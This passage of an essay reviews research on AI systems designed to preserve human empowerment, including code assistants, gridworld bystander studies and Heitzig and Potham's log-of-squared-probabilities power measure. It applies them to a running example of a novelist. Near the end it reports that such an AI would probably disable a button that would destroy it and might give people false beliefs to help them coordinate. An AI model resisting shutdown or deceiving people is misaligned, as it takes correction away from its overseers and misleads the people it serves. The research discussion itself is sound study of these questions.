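In 2023, before most of this work, Mitelut and colleagues argued that an AI could faithfully do what people intended and still leave them with less agency, because it could change their intentions. They simulated people taking advice from simple learning programs that were truthful and never coerced anyone. Chance biases in the advice could grow over time, and the programs could drastically change people's values even when other influences were ten to a hundred times stronger. Simulations like these show that such a loss is possible, but they don't show how likely it is. Mitelut and colleagues suggested fixed limits on how far an AI may influence values.

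Researchers have since tried more ambitious versions of the opposite approach, training an AI to increase human influence. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a programming assistant. Programmers write a lot of predictable, routine code, and they have little influence while writing it. The researchers trained the assistant to complete code only as far as a language model could predict it, and to stop when the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the standard one, and people accepted a larger share of them.

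This is a sensible way to build a programming assistant, but it would not work for a superintelligence. The assistant treats unpredictability as the sign that a person is deciding something. An AI that could predict every sentence of the novel would find no place to stop and would write the whole book, so it would need another way to recognise her decisions.

Helping one person may reduce another's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants in small simulated grids to help a user while a bystander pursued its own goals. The assistants could move boxes to open or block paths. The paper compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. In some grids, different actions by the bystander came to have the same result, as they do when the AI equalises the novelist's readers.

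In all but one case, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in between 27% and 61% of the grids, depending on what it could do and what it was trained to do. By the paper's definition, any reduction counts, however small. If the researchers counted in this way, an assistant with no real effect on the bystander might score about 50% by chance, so these results are not very alarming. The exception was an assistant that was trained to work out the user's goal and could also freeze the bystander, which reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of the grids. With the same power to freeze, an assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in only 27%.

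In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander, the new assistant left the bystander better off in 52% and made no significant difference in the others, but the user achieved less. A superintelligence that looked after everybody would have no bystanders, but it would still have to decide how much of one person's influence to give up for another's.

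### Power as the ability to reach one's goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that deals with some of these problems. In the form they favour, it is

power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … )

with one term for each goal the person might have. Each C is roughly the probability that she would reach that goal if she pursued it. If she could be certain of reaching any one of *k* goals, her power would be log₂ *k* bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A choice between two certain results is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of results, gives four terms of a quarter and is worth 0 bits.

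Their AI models what people would do if they had each of many possible goals, but forms no beliefs about which goals they actually have. It is like a God with most of middle knowledge, who knows what the novelist would do if she wanted to write and what she would do if she wanted to be a vet, but doesn't consider which she wants. The AI can therefore only make more outcomes available to her, not steer her life towards a particular one. Sharma and colleagues give a reason for this kind of restraint. They think people have to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs may disempower them even if it is benevolent.

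In a small simulation, a robot trained on this measure learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass. It did so in all five training runs without guessing where the person wanted to go.

An AI using this measure would offer its help instead of imposing it, which is an attractive result. Suppose the novelist has a 60% chance of 10,000 readers if she tries for them, and can be sure of having fewer if she prefers to be obscure. Her power is log₂ (0.36 + 1), or about 0.44 bits. If the AI guarantees her 10,000 readers whether or not she wants them, she can't be obscure, and her power falls to log₂ (1 + 0) = 0. If she can refuse the guarantee, she can be certain of either result, and her power rises to log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit.

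But if she accepts, she will have 10,000 readers because she asked for them, regardless of how good her book is. An AI that granted every request would give people enormous power by this measure and leave them with little to achieve. Her possible goals could include "winning 10,000 readers by writing well", and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to include goals about how a person reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. But the AI's designers would have to think of adding such a goal, because the measure can protect only the goals on its list.

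Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, conclude that such an AI would probably make binding commitments, because people can reach more of their goals if they know how it will react. This is close to Yudkowsky's stable rules, except that in their proof the AI commits to the policy it would have considered best anyway, so it becomes more predictable without giving up any of its aims.

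The formula can also protect a person's last choice. Taking her from 1 bit of power to 0 would leave her with no choice at all, and the formula can prevent the AI from justifying this by what others would gain. If those others have 1 bit each, no increase in their power can outweigh her loss as long as there are at most 2^ξ − 1 of them, where ξ is a setting the designers choose. This limit is one person when ξ is 1, seven when it is 3, and more than everyone now alive when it is 33. With a high setting, however, the AI would give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

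Some of the other predictions are less reassuring. An AI of this kind would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It would also limit how many options it offered, because people choose badly from long menus, but the limit is surprisingly high. In Heitzig and Potham's model, someone who picks what she wants 95% of the time from a menu of two would get a menu of about 18, from which she would pick what she wanted only about 53% of the time. The approach so far rests on proofs about simple situations and one very small simulation, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in all of it.

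### What each kind of help would let happen

A benevolent AI that leaves people some control has to allow some suffering that it could prevent. The amount and kind of suffering depend on how it helps.

| Kind of help | What it protects | What suffering it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Flat gift | The effect of a person's own choices on how she does | She may waste the gift, or need more than it provides |
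| Guaranteed minimum | Everyone from falling below a set level | Anything the level doesn't measure, and misfortunes that leave her above it |
| Stable rules | People's ability to plan | Bad luck and mistakes that the rules don't prevent, even when the AI sees them coming |
| Empowerment, measured by goals | The range of goals a person could reach | Pain, grief and regret that leave her abilities intact |

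A guaranteed minimum is the best protection against disaster, but it also does the most to weaken the link between people's choices and what happens. How much this matters depends on what the AI guarantees. An AI could guarantee that nobody dies from lightning without taking away much that people value, because hardly anyone wants their survival to depend on their skill at avoiding it. Guaranteeing writers an audience would take away something many of them care about, which is earning their readers.

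If the AI gives everyone the same sum, the money goes much further for a healthy writer than for one who needs a full-time carer. The AI could correct this by giving more to people with disabilities. That wouldn't weaken the link between their work and their income, as long as the amount didn't change with how hard they worked. Help can vary with a person's circumstances and still leave the results up to her, provided it doesn't vary with what she does.

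An AI that aimed at empowerment would sometimes be stricter than one that followed stable rules. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to give someone the means to harm herself only if it thought she most probably wouldn't, because an injury would leave her less able to reach her goals later. But it would aim to protect people's abilities rather than spare them pain, so it might let a man grieve for ten years if he could still do everything he might want to do. It might also hesitate to help a woman take irrevocable religious vows, though it would eventually do so, since taking them is one of the goals she could have.

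These kinds of help can be combined. A low guaranteed minimum or a flat gift can also be a stable rule if the AI publishes it and applies it to everyone. The hardest case is someone who is suffering badly in a way the rules don't cover. The AI must either let her suffer or make an exception. If it makes one, others will hope for exceptions too, and people may begin praying to it, as Yudkowsky feared.

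One commenter on *Free to Optimize* pointed out that people can despair, and wanted to be able to rest in an easier place now and then. The AI could make this a rule and give relief to anyone who asked, for as long as they wanted. The novelist might spend a winter in the easier place after a bad review and then go back to her desk. She would have decided both to leave and to return, and the AI would not have had to judge whether her misery was good for her. But a small child or a man in a coma can't ask. Someone else has to decide for them, and if the AI decides by a fixed rule, it will sometimes leave one of them in pain it could have ended.
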